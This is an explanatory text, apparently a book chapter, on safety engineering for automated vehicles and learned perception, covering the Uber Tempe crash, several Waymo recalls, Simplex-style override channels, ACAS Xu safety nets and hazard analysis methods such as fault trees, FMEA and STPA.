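A pedestrian three metres from the lane who walks towards it at 1.5 metres per second will enter it in two seconds. Software that predicts only one second ahead does not react yet. If it predicts three seconds ahead, it reacts at once, but it also reacts to people who walk up to the kerb and stop there. Some systems reduce such errors by predicting a typical path for each class of object, which works only if the model has classified the object correctly.

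Many systems also wait for several detections before they react, like the taxiing aircraft with its rule of six out of twelve. If the rule requires *n* detections in a row at *f* images per second, the wait is at least (*n* − 1) / *f* seconds. For six detections in a row at 30 images per second, that is 0.17 seconds, in which a car at 20 metres per second travels 3.3 metres. At ten images per second, the wait is half a second and the car travels ten metres. A single miss restarts the count, so the system tends to take longest to react to the people who are hardest to detect.

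The release rule decides when the brakes act. A common measure is the constant deceleration that would just avoid a collision, for a speed *v* and a distance *d*:

*a*_needed = *v*² / (2*d*)

At 20 metres per second, the car must brake at 4 metres per second squared to stop in time if the pedestrian is 50 metres away, and at 6 if she is 33 metres away. Waiting until the required deceleration reaches 6 gives her time to stop or step back, which avoids an unnecessary emergency stop. But if the brakes can achieve at most 7 metres per second squared, the car needs about 29 metres to stop, so waiting leaves less than five metres, or about a quarter of a second, for all other delays.

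Each setting can look reasonable by itself while the total delay is too long. In these examples, the higher confidence threshold and the confirmation rule together add a delay of two thirds of a second, or 13 metres of travel. Different teams often choose the two settings, but both have to fit into the same delay budget.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated test vehicle killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted the vehicle, a Volvo SUV, with an experimental driving system, and a human operator sat at the wheel to supervise it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) includes a timeline of the software's output:

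| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar) | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the SUV's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between not moving and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
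| 1.5 | Other | Not moving, partly in the SUV's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane |

The sensors detected the woman in time, but the software never predicted that she would cross the road. Whenever the software changed its classification of her, it stopped using her tracking history. It could not calculate a speed from a single position, so it usually treated her as stationary. If it classified her as a vehicle or bicycle in a lane and the classification held for a moment, it assumed that she would travel along that lane.

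At a walking pace of about 1.4 metres per second, she would have moved about four metres sideways, roughly the width of a lane, between 5.6 and 2.6 seconds before impact. The software could have detected this movement from her recorded positions, even with the wrong class. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changes.

The system never classified the pedestrian correctly, and doing so might also have helped. Although it was not designed to assume that pedestrians would cross away from a crosswalk, it could predict such a path from their speed if it continuously classified them as pedestrians.

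At 1.5 seconds, the software planned to steer around her to the right. By 1.2 seconds this was no longer possible, and the software detected an emergency. Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision would require decelerating at more than 7 metres per second squared, or changing the deceleration by more than 5 metres per second squared within a second.

The software then suppressed braking for one second. During this "action suppression", it checked the hazard and calculated another path, and the operator could take over. It did not alert the operator when the suppression began. One second later, the software still could not avoid the collision within its limits. Uber had not designed it to brake as hard as those limits allowed just to lessen the impact. Instead, the software sounded an alarm and began a plan to slow down gradually. The SUV hit the woman at 39 mph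 (about 63 km/h).

### Could the SUV have stopped?

A rough calculation shows how much the delay mattered. It estimates the distance left by adding up the speeds in the timeline, and assumes that the brakes reach full force at once and the woman stands still at the point of impact.

| | 2.6 seconds before impact | 1.2 seconds before impact |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 44.6 mph (19.9 m/s) | 43.2 mph (19.3 m/s) |
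| Distance left | About 50 m | About 22 m |
| Stopping distance at 7 m/s² | 28 m | 27 m |
| Deceleration needed | 4.0 m/s² | 8.4 m/s² |

If the SUV had braked 2.6 seconds before impact, it could have stopped with more than 20 metres to spare. If it had braked 1.2 seconds before impact, it would still have hit her, but at about 17 mph instead of 39.

The second result is too optimistic because the software limited how quickly braking could increase. Deceleration would have taken 1.4 seconds to reach 7 metres per second squared, longer than the time left. With this limit, the impact speed would have been about 35 mph. Braking from 2.6 seconds would still have been enough, since the stopping distance rises only to about 42 metres.

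Removing the suppression alone would therefore have made little difference. The software would have sounded the alarm a second earlier, but it would still have slowed the SUV only gradually, because it could not avoid the collision within its limits. The SUV could brake harder than those limits allowed, at an average of 0.92 *g* (about 9 metres per second squared) by the police's estimate, which would have stopped it in about 21 metres. Full braking 1.2 seconds before the impact might just have avoided it, but that leaves almost no time for the brakes to build up force.

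At 2.6 seconds before impact, the required braking was well below Uber's emergency limit, so the suppression rule would not have applied, but the system lacked a correct prediction of the woman's path. At 1.2 seconds, the suppression, the limits on braking and the rule against hard braking in an unavoidable collision prevented most of what the system could still have done.

### The operator as the last safeguard

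Uber told investigators that it had introduced the suppression because the system might detect a hazard where there was none and carry out an extreme manoeuvre. The company relied on the operator to recognise real emergencies and intervene.

The operator looked down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had placed her phone, from six seconds until about one second before the impact. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the impact and braked after it. She had spent 34% of the driving time on public roads looking down there. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause, and found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

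It also found that Uber had not adequately recognised the risk of automation complacency, a tendency to stop paying attention to a system that usually works. Uber's test vehicles had driven the same route about 50,000 times, and one operator supervised each vehicle alone. The alarm came only 0.2 seconds before the impact, so the operator could have prevented the collision only if she had already been watching the road.

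### Waymo vehicles that passed school buses

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities, so nobody is at the wheel to correct a wrong decision. Drivers in the United States generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights while children get on or off. In autumn 2025, some Waymo vehicles slowed or stopped for such a bus, then drove on before it had turned off its lights or retracted its stop arm.

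Waymo explained this behaviour in its recall filing for 3,067 vehicles, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo's software has a rule against impeding priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. The rule caused no such problem until an August 2025 software release changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that the stopped car was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and the rule then made the car drive on.

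The fault therefore came from combining a new predictor with an old rule. Testing the predictor alone might not have revealed it, and testing the rule with the old predictor could not have. Waymo found 12 traffic citations related to the fault, but no collisions.

The cause field in the filing to NHTSA is empty. The filing also does not specify whether the predictor is a trained model, whether its predictions had become less accurate, or which part of the software calculated that the car was impeding the bus. Between 5 and 17 November 2025, Waymo installed a remedy that changed the priorities so that staying stopped for the bus comes before clearing the way. The remedy also included other, unspecified improvements around school buses.

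The school district in Austin, Texas, reported five more incidents in November, after the software update, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update was an adequate remedy, because most of the known incidents had happened after it. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, as The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports.

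At least one of the later cases had a different immediate cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo vehicle in Austin stopped for a school bus and queried a remote assistant about whether the bus had active signals. The NTSB, which is investigating, found that the assistant answered "No". The car then passed the bus while the stop arms were still out. The software had correctly stopped the car, but the decision to move again depended on one person's mistaken answer. Human drivers also passed the bus, for a total of six vehicles.

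### Water on a fast road

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo vehicle came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. The vehicle detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on, according to Waymo's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The flood in the San Antonio area swept it away (FOX 7 Austin, *Waymo software recall issued after vehicle swept away by Texas floodwaters*). Waymo then recalled 3,791 vehicles.

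The sensors and the detector evidently worked well enough to make the car slow down, so the failure probably occurred in a later step. The software may have underestimated the water's depth, required more certainty before stopping, or followed a rule that permits slow driving through water. Each possibility would require a different fix, but the field for the cause is blank in this filing too, and the rest of the filing does not give enough detail to choose between them.

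As an interim remedy, Waymo restricted driving when and where faster roads were more likely to flood. This does not change how the car reacts to water it has detected. The May filing describes a final remedy as still in development and gives no date. NHTSA noted that Waymo had not supplied a remedy and required an amended report.

### Closed lanes and hidden officers

A third recall, of 3,871 vehicles in the summer of 2026, concerned cars that entered freeway construction zones. On one day in May, seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes near San Francisco. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says the software wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the zone. This covers both a failure to detect the zone and a wrong decision after detecting it, so it does not identify which part of the software was responsible.

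For this recall, Waymo did supply a software remedy. It improved the recognition of construction zones, reduced the speed when the car might be in one, and changed the priorities. All affected vehicles had it by the end of June. But between 1 October and 9 November, the fleet had 11 further incidents in closed lanes, without collisions or injuries, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). California banned Waymo from its freeways, and Waymo stopped driving on freeways nationwide while it worked on another remedy. The new incidents may not have had the same cause as the earlier ones.

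On the same day, Waymo filed another recall over a collision at an intersection where police were directing traffic. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the car had followed an officer's directions before something temporarily hid the officer from it. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* adds that passing traffic blocked the view, the intersection looked clear, and the car moved off and collided with another vehicle.

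If that account is right, the car followed the instruction to stop only until the officer was out of view. A tracker that drops a hidden pedestrian too early causes a similar problem. Software that stores the officer's position also has to store the instruction until another officer's signal or a change in the scene replaces it.

Such incidents do not measure the fleet's overall safety. Rivers notes Waymo's claim that its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Even if that claim is correct, the fleet could still handle school buses badly.

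### How much evidence should it take to brake?

Uber's concern about false alarms was reasonable, given the risk of rear-end collisions. But reducing false alarms by waiting longer also makes the system react later to real people.

If a person is in the path with probability *P*, hard braking does less expected harm than driving on when:

*P* × (harm of not braking for a person) > (1 − *P*) × (harm of braking for nothing)

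Suppose needless hard braking does, on average, one hundredth of the harm of failing to brake for a person. The car should then brake once the probability that a person is in its path exceeds about 1%. This threshold should be lower on an empty road, where needless braking does almost no harm, and higher when a lorry is close behind, so no fixed confidence threshold is right in both situations.

The harm from needless braking is hard to estimate. In the 18 months before the Tempe crash, Uber's test vehicles had 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test vehicle from behind. These rear-end collisions are consistent with unexpected braking, but the NTSB gives no cause for them, and human drivers also run into cars that brake for good reasons.

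The formula also leaves out the value of waiting. Another half second of images may show that the object is only a shadow. Waiting adds little risk while the car still has distance to spare, as the SUV in Tempe did 2.6 seconds before impact. Uber's one-second pause began only when the required braking exceeded the software's limits, and by then the car had no distance to spare. The NTSB concluded that the restriction on emergency braking had increased the risk of testing on public roads. Uber later changed the system to apply its maximum permitted braking even when this can only make a collision less severe.

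A car can brake gently at first when its evidence is doubtful, as it can when its sensors disagree. Braking at 2 metres per second squared for one second from 44.6 mph shortens the distance it then needs to stop at 7 metres per second squared from 28 to 23 metres. Gentle braking also gives the car behind more time to react, and after a false alarm the passengers have only been slowed briefly.

Gentle braking helps only if the software stops the car when the doubt remains. The Waymo vehicle in the flood slowed down but then drove into the water. Stopping whenever there is doubt isn't safe either. In early May 2026, a Waymo vehicle blocked traffic in Austin, apparently because of water on the road. Witnesses told FOX 7 Austin that human drivers in the next lane got through without trouble.

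The balance of risks is different for a car that has already stopped. Staying a few seconds longer behind a school bus usually does little harm, whereas driving on could kill a child. Before driving on, the software should have positive evidence that the reason for stopping has ended, such as a retracted stop arm. Failing to detect the reason for a moment isn't enough. But the car can't wait indefinitely, because it might be blocking an ambulance. Waymo's rule about priority vehicles had that legitimate purpose and became dangerous only when a different part of the software changed. Tests of each new predictor therefore have to include the rules that act on its output, with the car already stopped as well as moving.

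## An independent channel that can override the model

In Tempe, the last safeguard against a wrong decision by the software was a person, who was looking down. Designers can give that role to a second program. The trained model is part of a complex channel that does the whole task, such as driving across a city. The second program, called the simple channel, has one job, such as stopping the car before it hits something, and engineers can analyse it much more fully. If the two conflict, the simple channel's command replaces the complex channel's.

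Overriding differs from voting because the channels do not have equal authority. The simple channel cannot handle normal driving, but no other channel can override its brake command. It also does more than a plausibility check, which rejects a value and leaves other software to continue without it. An override channel estimates the danger independently and can bring the vehicle to a safe state itself.

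Control engineers call this a Simplex architecture. It is attractive because they have to prove only that the simple channel works and takes over in time, not that the complex channel is correct.

### The last moment to take over

The simple channel must take over while it can still reach a safe outcome. Suppose a car approaches a stationary obstacle at speed *v* and distance *d*, and its brakes reach a deceleration *a* after a delay *L*. The channel can still stop the car if:

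*v* × *L* + *v*² / (2*a*) ≤ *d*

The channel checks this condition at intervals, so it has to brake if the condition would no longer hold at the next check. At 20 metres per second, with a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared and a delay of 0.1 seconds, the car needs 30.6 metres to stop. It travels another 2 metres between checks, which are 0.1 seconds apart, so the channel has to act when the obstacle is 32.6 metres away. If it acts at 25 metres, the car hits the obstacle at about 8.8 metres per second (32 km/h).

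Uber's emergency logic, by contrast, reacted only when this moment had passed.

Sometimes the sensor detects an obstacle only when the car is already too close to stop, so the simple channel has to limit the car's speed beforehand.

### A lidar check on a learned detector

In *Perception Simplex*, Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) worked out such a speed limit for a car running Baidu's Apollo software. They reviewed four fatal crashes with public investigation reports, including the one in Tempe, and concluded that the most common fault was failing to detect that an obstacle was there. Their simple channel guards only against this fault. The group's Synergistic Redundancy design also separates the driving layer from the safety layer, and lets the two support each other.

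The simple channel uses Depth Clustering, a geometric algorithm with no trained parts. A lidar has several lasers stacked vertically. In each direction, the algorithm starts with the lowest beam and calculates the slope between each point and the next:

slope = arctan(difference in height / difference in distance)

The slope is near 0° on a flat road and near 90° on the back of a car. The algorithm marks an obstacle if the slope changes by more than 10° from one point to the next. Because the beam angles and the sensor's height are known, Bansal and colleagues could calculate the lowest obstacle that this rule is certain to find at each distance, which nobody can do for a trained detector.

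The simple channel's task is also easier than the detector's. To avoid a collision, it only has to determine which part of the road is blocked and how far away the obstacle is. It doesn't have to distinguish a van from a cow or work out what is hidden behind either. An error that puts the obstacle too close only makes the car more cautious.

The channel applies the emergency brake if the lidar shows an obstacle where Apollo reports none, and if the car and the obstacle could collide within the time the car needs to stop. To check for a possible collision, it assumes that the obstacle may accelerate as hard as it physically can. A car travelling at 17.7 metres per second takes about 2.4 seconds to stop if it brakes at 7.5 metres per second squared. In that time, a pedestrian who accelerates at 1.5 metres per second squared could cover about four metres. If the channel did not check whether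 Apollo had already reported an obstacle, the car would brake for many people who were just standing on the pavement.

### A limit of 17.71 metres per second

Solving the stopping condition for speed gives the limit:

*v*_max = √((*a* × *L*)² + 2*a* × *D*) − *a* × *L*

Here *D* is the distance at which the channel reliably detects the obstacle, minus a safety margin. For the simulated car and an obstacle 0.75 metres high, Bansal and colleagues obtained 17.71 metres per second (64 km/h). This speed implies a reliable detection distance of only about 21 metres, although the lidar has a range of 100 metres. Beyond that detection distance, the lidar's beams are too far apart to guarantee that enough of them hit the obstacle. A lidar with more lasers would raise the limit.

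The calculation uses a delay of 0.01 seconds, which is too short for a guarantee that has to cover the worst case. In the team's measurements, the simple channel's two programs took up to 0.038 and 0.010 seconds. Using the sum of these times lowers the limit slightly, to about 17.4 metres per second. The measurements also leave out the time spent waiting for data. If the lidar completes ten turns a second, waiting for a full turn would lower the limit a little further, to about 16.7 metres per second.

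In the simulation, the team deleted the obstacle from Apollo's detections while the car drove towards a stationary vehicle. They tried starting speeds from 5 to 40 metres per second and distances from 10 to 100 metres, with ten runs for each combination, then repeated the runs with full braking from the start. At starting speeds below the limit, the override did exactly as well as immediate braking. Some collisions were unavoidable even then, such as those in runs that began ten metres from the obstacle at 15 metres per second. Above the limit, the override led to more collisions than immediate braking.

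They also ran the algorithm on lidar recordings from 16 of Waymo's public driving scenes, all in clear weather. The recordings contained 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a risk of collision. An automatic comparison counted 7,402 as detected. They inspected the other 163 by hand and attributed 153 to inaccurate labels and 10 to a vehicle that the algorithm had split in two. They concluded that the algorithm had missed no obstacles.

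That is encouraging, but the number of independent cases is much smaller than 7,565, because the same vehicles appear in many successive scans. All ten split detections were of one vehicle. The proof covers the step that separates obstacles from the ground, but not the later steps that remove noise and group the points, which the simple channel also uses.

### A table of the network's mistakes

The simple channel in *Perception Simplex* has to detect the model's errors while the car is driving. For some tasks, engineers can find the errors before the system goes into service. ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, uses the positions and movements of two aircraft to choose one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. It looks up the advisory in tables that its designers calculated in advance. As *Safety Verification of Neural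 Network Controlled Systems* (2020) explains, the tables take up more than 2 GB, too much for older aircraft computers, so researchers proposed replacing them with 45 neural networks that need about 3 MB.

The networks reproduce the tables least well when the aircraft needs to turn, which is when accuracy matters most. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compared five of the 45 networks with the tables. The networks agreed with the tables in 92–99% of cases where the tables required no manoeuvre, but in only 57–70% of cases where the tables required a turn. The comparison counts every difference equally, so some of these disagreements may be harmless, such as a strong left turn in place of a weak one. But most table entries require no manoeuvre, so an overall accuracy figure would hide the lower agreement on turns.

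*Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour, De Grancey and colleagues, 2021) proposes a hybrid that combines the network with a list of stored advisories, called a Safety Net. Engineers compare the network with the original tables in advance and add the correct advisory to the list wherever they cannot confirm that the two agree. In flight, a small program checks the list first. If the list has an entry for the current situation, the program issues the stored advisory, and otherwise it uses the network's output. The team divided part of the input range into 304,000 boxes and checked the network's outputs throughout each one with formal verification, which proves a property mathematically instead of sampling it. They did this for only one value of the time to loss of vertical separation and one pair of aircraft speeds.

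Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, built hybrids for two simplified, open-source relatives of the system and checked every point in their tables:

| | Turning advisories | Climb and descent advisories |
|---|---|---|
| Points where the network is right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the list of corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

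A less accurate network makes the list longer but doesn't make the system less safe, so in this limited sense the override makes the model's errors harmless. *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* applies a certification argument to the ACAS Xu hybrid. As Christensen and colleagues summarise it, the tables are the specification, so showing agreement with every entry completes the verification.

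The argument works because the table has finitely many entries and the right answer to each is known. Neither is true of camera images. Even with a table, Christensen and colleagues' guarantee holds only at the listed points. Their turning system divides each full circle of angles into 41 values, which are 9° apart if evenly spaced, and the software rounds the real angle to the nearest one. They also warn that the full systems have far more states, so a hybrid for real aircraft would be considerably larger.

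The tables may contain errors. Boniol and colleagues tested them against ten properties that earlier researchers had expected the system to have, and four failed in at least one table, so either the tables or the expectations are wrong. A Safety Net would reproduce any error in the tables.

It's also unclear whether this task needs a neural network. Boniol and colleagues compressed each 944 MB table into a decision diagram of 1.8 to 2.8 MB by merging the parts that lead to the same advisories. The diagrams give exactly the same advisories as the tables, and on a desktop computer they were faster on average than the networks. They don't store the scores behind the advisories, which the system needs to avoid several aircraft at once, but for a single intruder engineers can leave out the complex channel.

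### Do the model's errors become harmless?

If the complex channel and the simple one each fail dangerously once in 1,000 uses, and their failures are independent, both fail together once in a million uses. This is the usual argument for an override. It assumes that the channels share nothing and that the simple channel can respond to every error the model makes, but these assumptions rarely hold completely.

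| Assumption | Probability of a dangerous failure per use |
|---|---|
| Independent channels, and the simple one covers every kind of error | 10⁻⁶ |
| The same, but both use a sensor that fails once in 100,000 uses | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| No shared sensor, but the simple channel covers only 90% of the model's errors | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Shared sensor and 90% coverage | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ |

The shared sensor keeps the total from falling below about 10⁻⁵, as in the common-cause calculation for voting. Making the model ten times more reliable would reduce the total in the second row only from 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ to about 1.0 × 10⁻⁵. If the learned detector and the simple channel use the same lidar, dirt on its window can make both fail. Giving the simple channel its own sensor would then help more than improving the model.

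Incomplete coverage is an even bigger problem in this example, and an accident record shows what an override would have covered. *Perception Simplex* can't respond to a school bus with flashing lights, because a car that drives past the bus has no obstacle in its way. It can't respond to the No Entry sign beside the taxiway for the same reason. Flood water probably either registers as flat ground in an algorithm that measures slopes or returns no points at all. The formal guarantee covers only obstacles above a minimum height that are stationary or moving away from the car.

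The override might not have helped in Tempe either. Bansal and colleagues say the software ignored the pedestrian's existence, but according to the NTSB's timeline, it had detected her and predicted her path wrongly. *Perception Simplex* brakes only for obstacles missing from the complex channel's list, so it would probably have treated her as detected and not braked.

Weather can make the simple channel fail in the same conditions in which the model needs help. Bansal and colleagues give a rule of thumb that haze reduces the lidar's range to a tenth and dense fog to a hundredth, which leaves the simulated car with ten metres in haze and one metre in fog. Their formula then limits its speed to about 12 metres per second (44 km/h) in haze and 3.6 (13 km/h) in fog. The guarantee holds only if the car measures the visibility correctly and slows down, and the team leaves that measurement to other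 work.

### When the simple channel is wrong

An override channel has authority over the controls, so its own errors can cause accidents. The stall protections on the two Airbus aircraft that pitched down over the Indian Ocean and near Bilbao were such overrides. Both were conventional software with a narrow task, and both overrode crews who were flying safely. The crew near Bilbao could switch the protection off, but a driverless car has no crew to do this.

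*Perception Simplex* treats every false obstacle from the lidar algorithm as one that Apollo missed. If the algorithm mistakes spray from a lorry for a solid object and Apollo correctly reports nothing, the car brakes. The design therefore adds false alarms that cause braking, as one-out-of-two voting does. The proof doesn't limit these false alarms because it leaves out the steps that reduce them.

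Bansal and colleagues report little unnecessary braking in a run without injected faults. But this was a mild test, because the car started at 1 metre per second with one obstacle in the next lane. In the high-speed simulations, the car sometimes stopped safely even from above its speed limit, and they give early braking for false obstacles as one reason.

Waiting for several scans or braking gently at first would soften the effect of false alarms, but either measure lowers the safe speed.

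The simple channel also can't determine whether an intervention would make things worse. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a deer jumping in front of the car. If Apollo hasn't detected the deer, the channel brakes. Once Apollo detects it, the channel releases the brakes, even if the car then hits the deer, because the alternative might be a worse collision with another vehicle. This is reasonable if Apollo has compared the alternatives, but the channel can't check whether it has.

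### Networks that go straight from sensors to a trajectory

Some developers train a single end-to-end network to turn sensor data directly into a trajectory, the path and speed the car should follow over the next few seconds. Such a network doesn't have to produce any list of objects, tracks or predictions. Without these intermediate results, assessing the processing stage by stage may seem pointless.

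There is a good case for such networks. Conventional software discards information whenever one program passes its results to the next. A box labelled "pedestrian", for example, doesn't show whether the person is looking at a phone. Developers also tune each program to its own score, which may have little to do with how well the car drives, whereas end-to-end training can adjust the whole network to improve the final trajectory. Some of the failures in Tempe and at the school buses arose in the connections between programs. A network without those connections can't fail in exactly these ways, though it may learn equally harmful behaviour that is harder to find.

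An end-to-end network combines detection, tracking, prediction and planning into one larger stage, but it replaces only the middle of the pipeline. The camera can still slip in its mount, and the pre-processing can still swap two colours. Conversion to 8-bit numbers can still change the output, and a slow run can deliver the trajectory too late. Other software still has to turn the trajectory into steering and braking, and an independent channel can still override it. Engineers can assess all of these stages as before.

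Losing the interfaces inside that stage makes testing harder. Engineers can test a detector on thousands of recorded pedestrians because each image has a right answer. But a scene may have many acceptable trajectories, so more of the evidence has to come from slower closed-loop tests.

Faults are also harder to explain and repair when a model outputs only trajectories. The NTSB could reconstruct the Tempe crash because Uber's software had recorded how it classified the woman and what path it predicted for her at each moment. Trajectories alone would have shown investigators that the car was going to continue, but not whether the software had failed to detect the woman or had mispredicted her path. Waymo could use a rule that gives staying stopped for a school bus priority over clearing the way. A developer without such a rule has to retrain the network, which can change its behaviour in unrelated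 situations, so the developer has to repeat the other tests as well.

An end-to-end network also needs a different override, because *Perception Simplex* compares two lists of obstacles and such a network may not output one. The speed limit still works because it doesn't depend on that list. For emergency braking, the simple channel could check whether the planned trajectory passes through an obstacle that the lidar detects. This would also catch cases in which the network detected an object but assessed it incorrectly. But the channel could no longer distinguish a deer that the network missed from one that it detected and planned to hit, so it would have to brake for both.

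Manufacturers have begun to combine the two approaches. In January 2026, Nvidia described its driving software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA as an end-to-end system that drives the car, with a conventional safety system running in parallel. The benefit of adding the second system depends on whether the two share cameras, which one prevails when they conflict, and whether the safety system takes over early enough to stop the car. If the conventional system contains trained detectors of its own, it is a second complex channel, and its engineers can't calculate its limits as Bansal and colleagues did for a slope rule.

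Developers can also train an end-to-end network to display the objects it has found alongside its planned path. This helps with diagnosis, but the network may display a pedestrian correctly and still plan a path that ignores her. Engineers can test whether the path depends on her by removing her from the simulated scene and checking whether the path changes.

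## Assessing the whole path: hazard analysis, failure targets and standards

To choose the right safeguards, designers need to know which failures lead to harm. An assessor identifies these failures by starting from a hazard and working back through every stage that could cause it.

In an invented example, a driverless car with one forward camera is travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) at dusk. It can brake at 7 metres per second squared, so it needs 16 metres to stop. A pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van 26 metres ahead. That leaves 10 metres, or 0.66 seconds, for everything that has to happen before the brakes act. The hazard is that the car does not brake in time.

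### Fault trees

An analyst draws a fault tree from the top down. The hazard stands at the top, its possible causes below it, and the causes of those causes below them, down to events whose frequency somebody can estimate. An "or" gate joins events that are each sufficient, and an "and" gate joins events that have to occur together. For rare events under an "or" gate:

P(A or B) ≈ P(A) + P(B)

Under an "and" gate, the probabilities multiply if the events are independent, as they do for redundant channels.

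In the example, either the brakes do not respond or no command reaches them in time. The command can be missing or late because the image is unusable, pre-processing removes the pedestrian, the model misses her too often, or post-processing discards or delays the detection. These failures all sit under "or" gates, so any one is enough to cause the hazard.

A lidar override would add an "and" gate, because both channels would then have to fail. If the two sensors share a power supply, its failure appears on both sides of that gate, and the analyst can see that the second channel does not protect against that failure.

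Fault trees traditionally contain component failures. They can also contain functional insufficiencies, as Pai's does, but only those the analyst has thought of. They handle delays poorly because an event in the tree either happens or doesn't.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) runs in the opposite direction. The analyst lists every part, every way it can fail, the effect on the system and the means of detection. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) counts it among the basic tools for safety-critical systems. A few rows for the car might look like this:

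| Part | Failure | Effect | How the car could detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Film of dirt on the lens | Late detection | Dirt check, if it works at dusk |
| Pre-processing | Wrong brightness range | Low scores for dark clothing | Reference image at start-up |
| Model | Misses a dark coat against a hedge | No brake command | Not at all, with one channel |
| Tracker | Deletes the pedestrian's history | Confirmation starts again | Check on lost tracks |
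| Brakes | Low pressure | Longer stopping distance | Pressure sensor |

The method covers individual parts thoroughly and shows which failures would go unnoticed. But the analyst usually considers one failure at a time and looks for departures from the specification, so the method tends to miss accidents in which every part meets its specification.

### System-theoretic process analysis

Nancy Leveson, who with John Knight had run the experiment with 27 missile-defence programs, developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) with such accidents in mind. It treats safety as a problem of control and has four steps:

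1. Name the losses to avoid and the hazards that lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows what each controller can command and what feedback it receives.
3. For each command, ask when it would be dangerous to omit it, to give it, to give it too early or too late, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long.
4. Look for the reasons why the controller might do so, including wrong or missing information about the road.

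To examine how the car could brake too late, the analyst adds up the delays. In daylight, the camera takes 30 images a second. The software waits for six detections in a row, which takes 0.17 seconds, and the rest of the path takes 0.2 seconds. At dusk, the camera halves its image rate to collect more light, as described in its data sheet. The detector also takes 0.25 seconds longer to find a dark figure, which is within its specification.

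| Conditions | Total delay | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 0.37 s | Car stops with 4.4 m to spare |
| Lower image rate only | 0.53 s | Car stops with 1.9 m to spare |
| Later detection only | 0.62 s | Car stops with 0.7 m to spare |
| Both, at dusk | 0.78 s | Car hits the pedestrian at 5 m/s (18 km/h) |

FMEA would probably miss this collision, because neither change is a failure and neither causes a collision by itself. A fault tree could show the combination under an "and" gate, but only if the analyst already suspected it.

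STPA gives no probabilities, it can produce more scenarios than a team can follow up, and its results depend on who takes part in the analysis. It also can't reveal that a particular network is bad at detecting people in dark coats, so someone still has to test the network to find that out.

Older methods can also find hazards that build up over time. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, used a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which analysts ask what happens if a quantity is too high or too low, or arrives too late. Their simulated delivery vehicle could cross an unsafe zone briefly, but spending about 20 time steps there in total endangered its cargo, a limit that tests of single decisions would not have revealed.

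### Splitting the failure target

Suppose the manufacturer permits the car to fail in at most one in 10,000 such encounters. If a car has one such encounter in 1,000 hours, that is 10⁻⁷ failures per hour. Engineers then divide the allowance among the stages. These shares are invented:

| Stage | Share per encounter | What counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | Dirt, glare or a hardware fault that spoils the images |
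| Pre-processing | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | Cropping or filtering that removes the pedestrian |
| Model | 7 × 10⁻⁵ | Too many misses in one encounter, including those caused by the chip |
| Post-processing | 10⁻⁵ | A correct detection discarded or confirmed too late |
| Brakes | 10⁻⁶ | Too little braking force |
| Reserve | 9 × 10⁻⁶ | Rare combinations that belong to no single stage |
| Total | 10⁻⁴ | |

The model gets the largest share because its errors are the hardest to reduce. The National Academies describe choosing an accuracy target as a trade-off among the cost of collecting data, the resulting error rate, and the cost of handling errors elsewhere in the design.

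Adding the shares is safe even if the failures are correlated, because the probability that at least one event occurs can never exceed the sum of their probabilities. Multiplying probabilities under an "and" gate can underestimate the risk when failures are correlated, so a budget for a single path is more trustworthy than one that relies on two channels being independent.

Like Pai's calculation, the budget gives no number for coding errors. Its reserve also can't cover the late braking in the example, which would happen in every similar encounter at dusk rather than in nine per million, so the designers have to prevent it.

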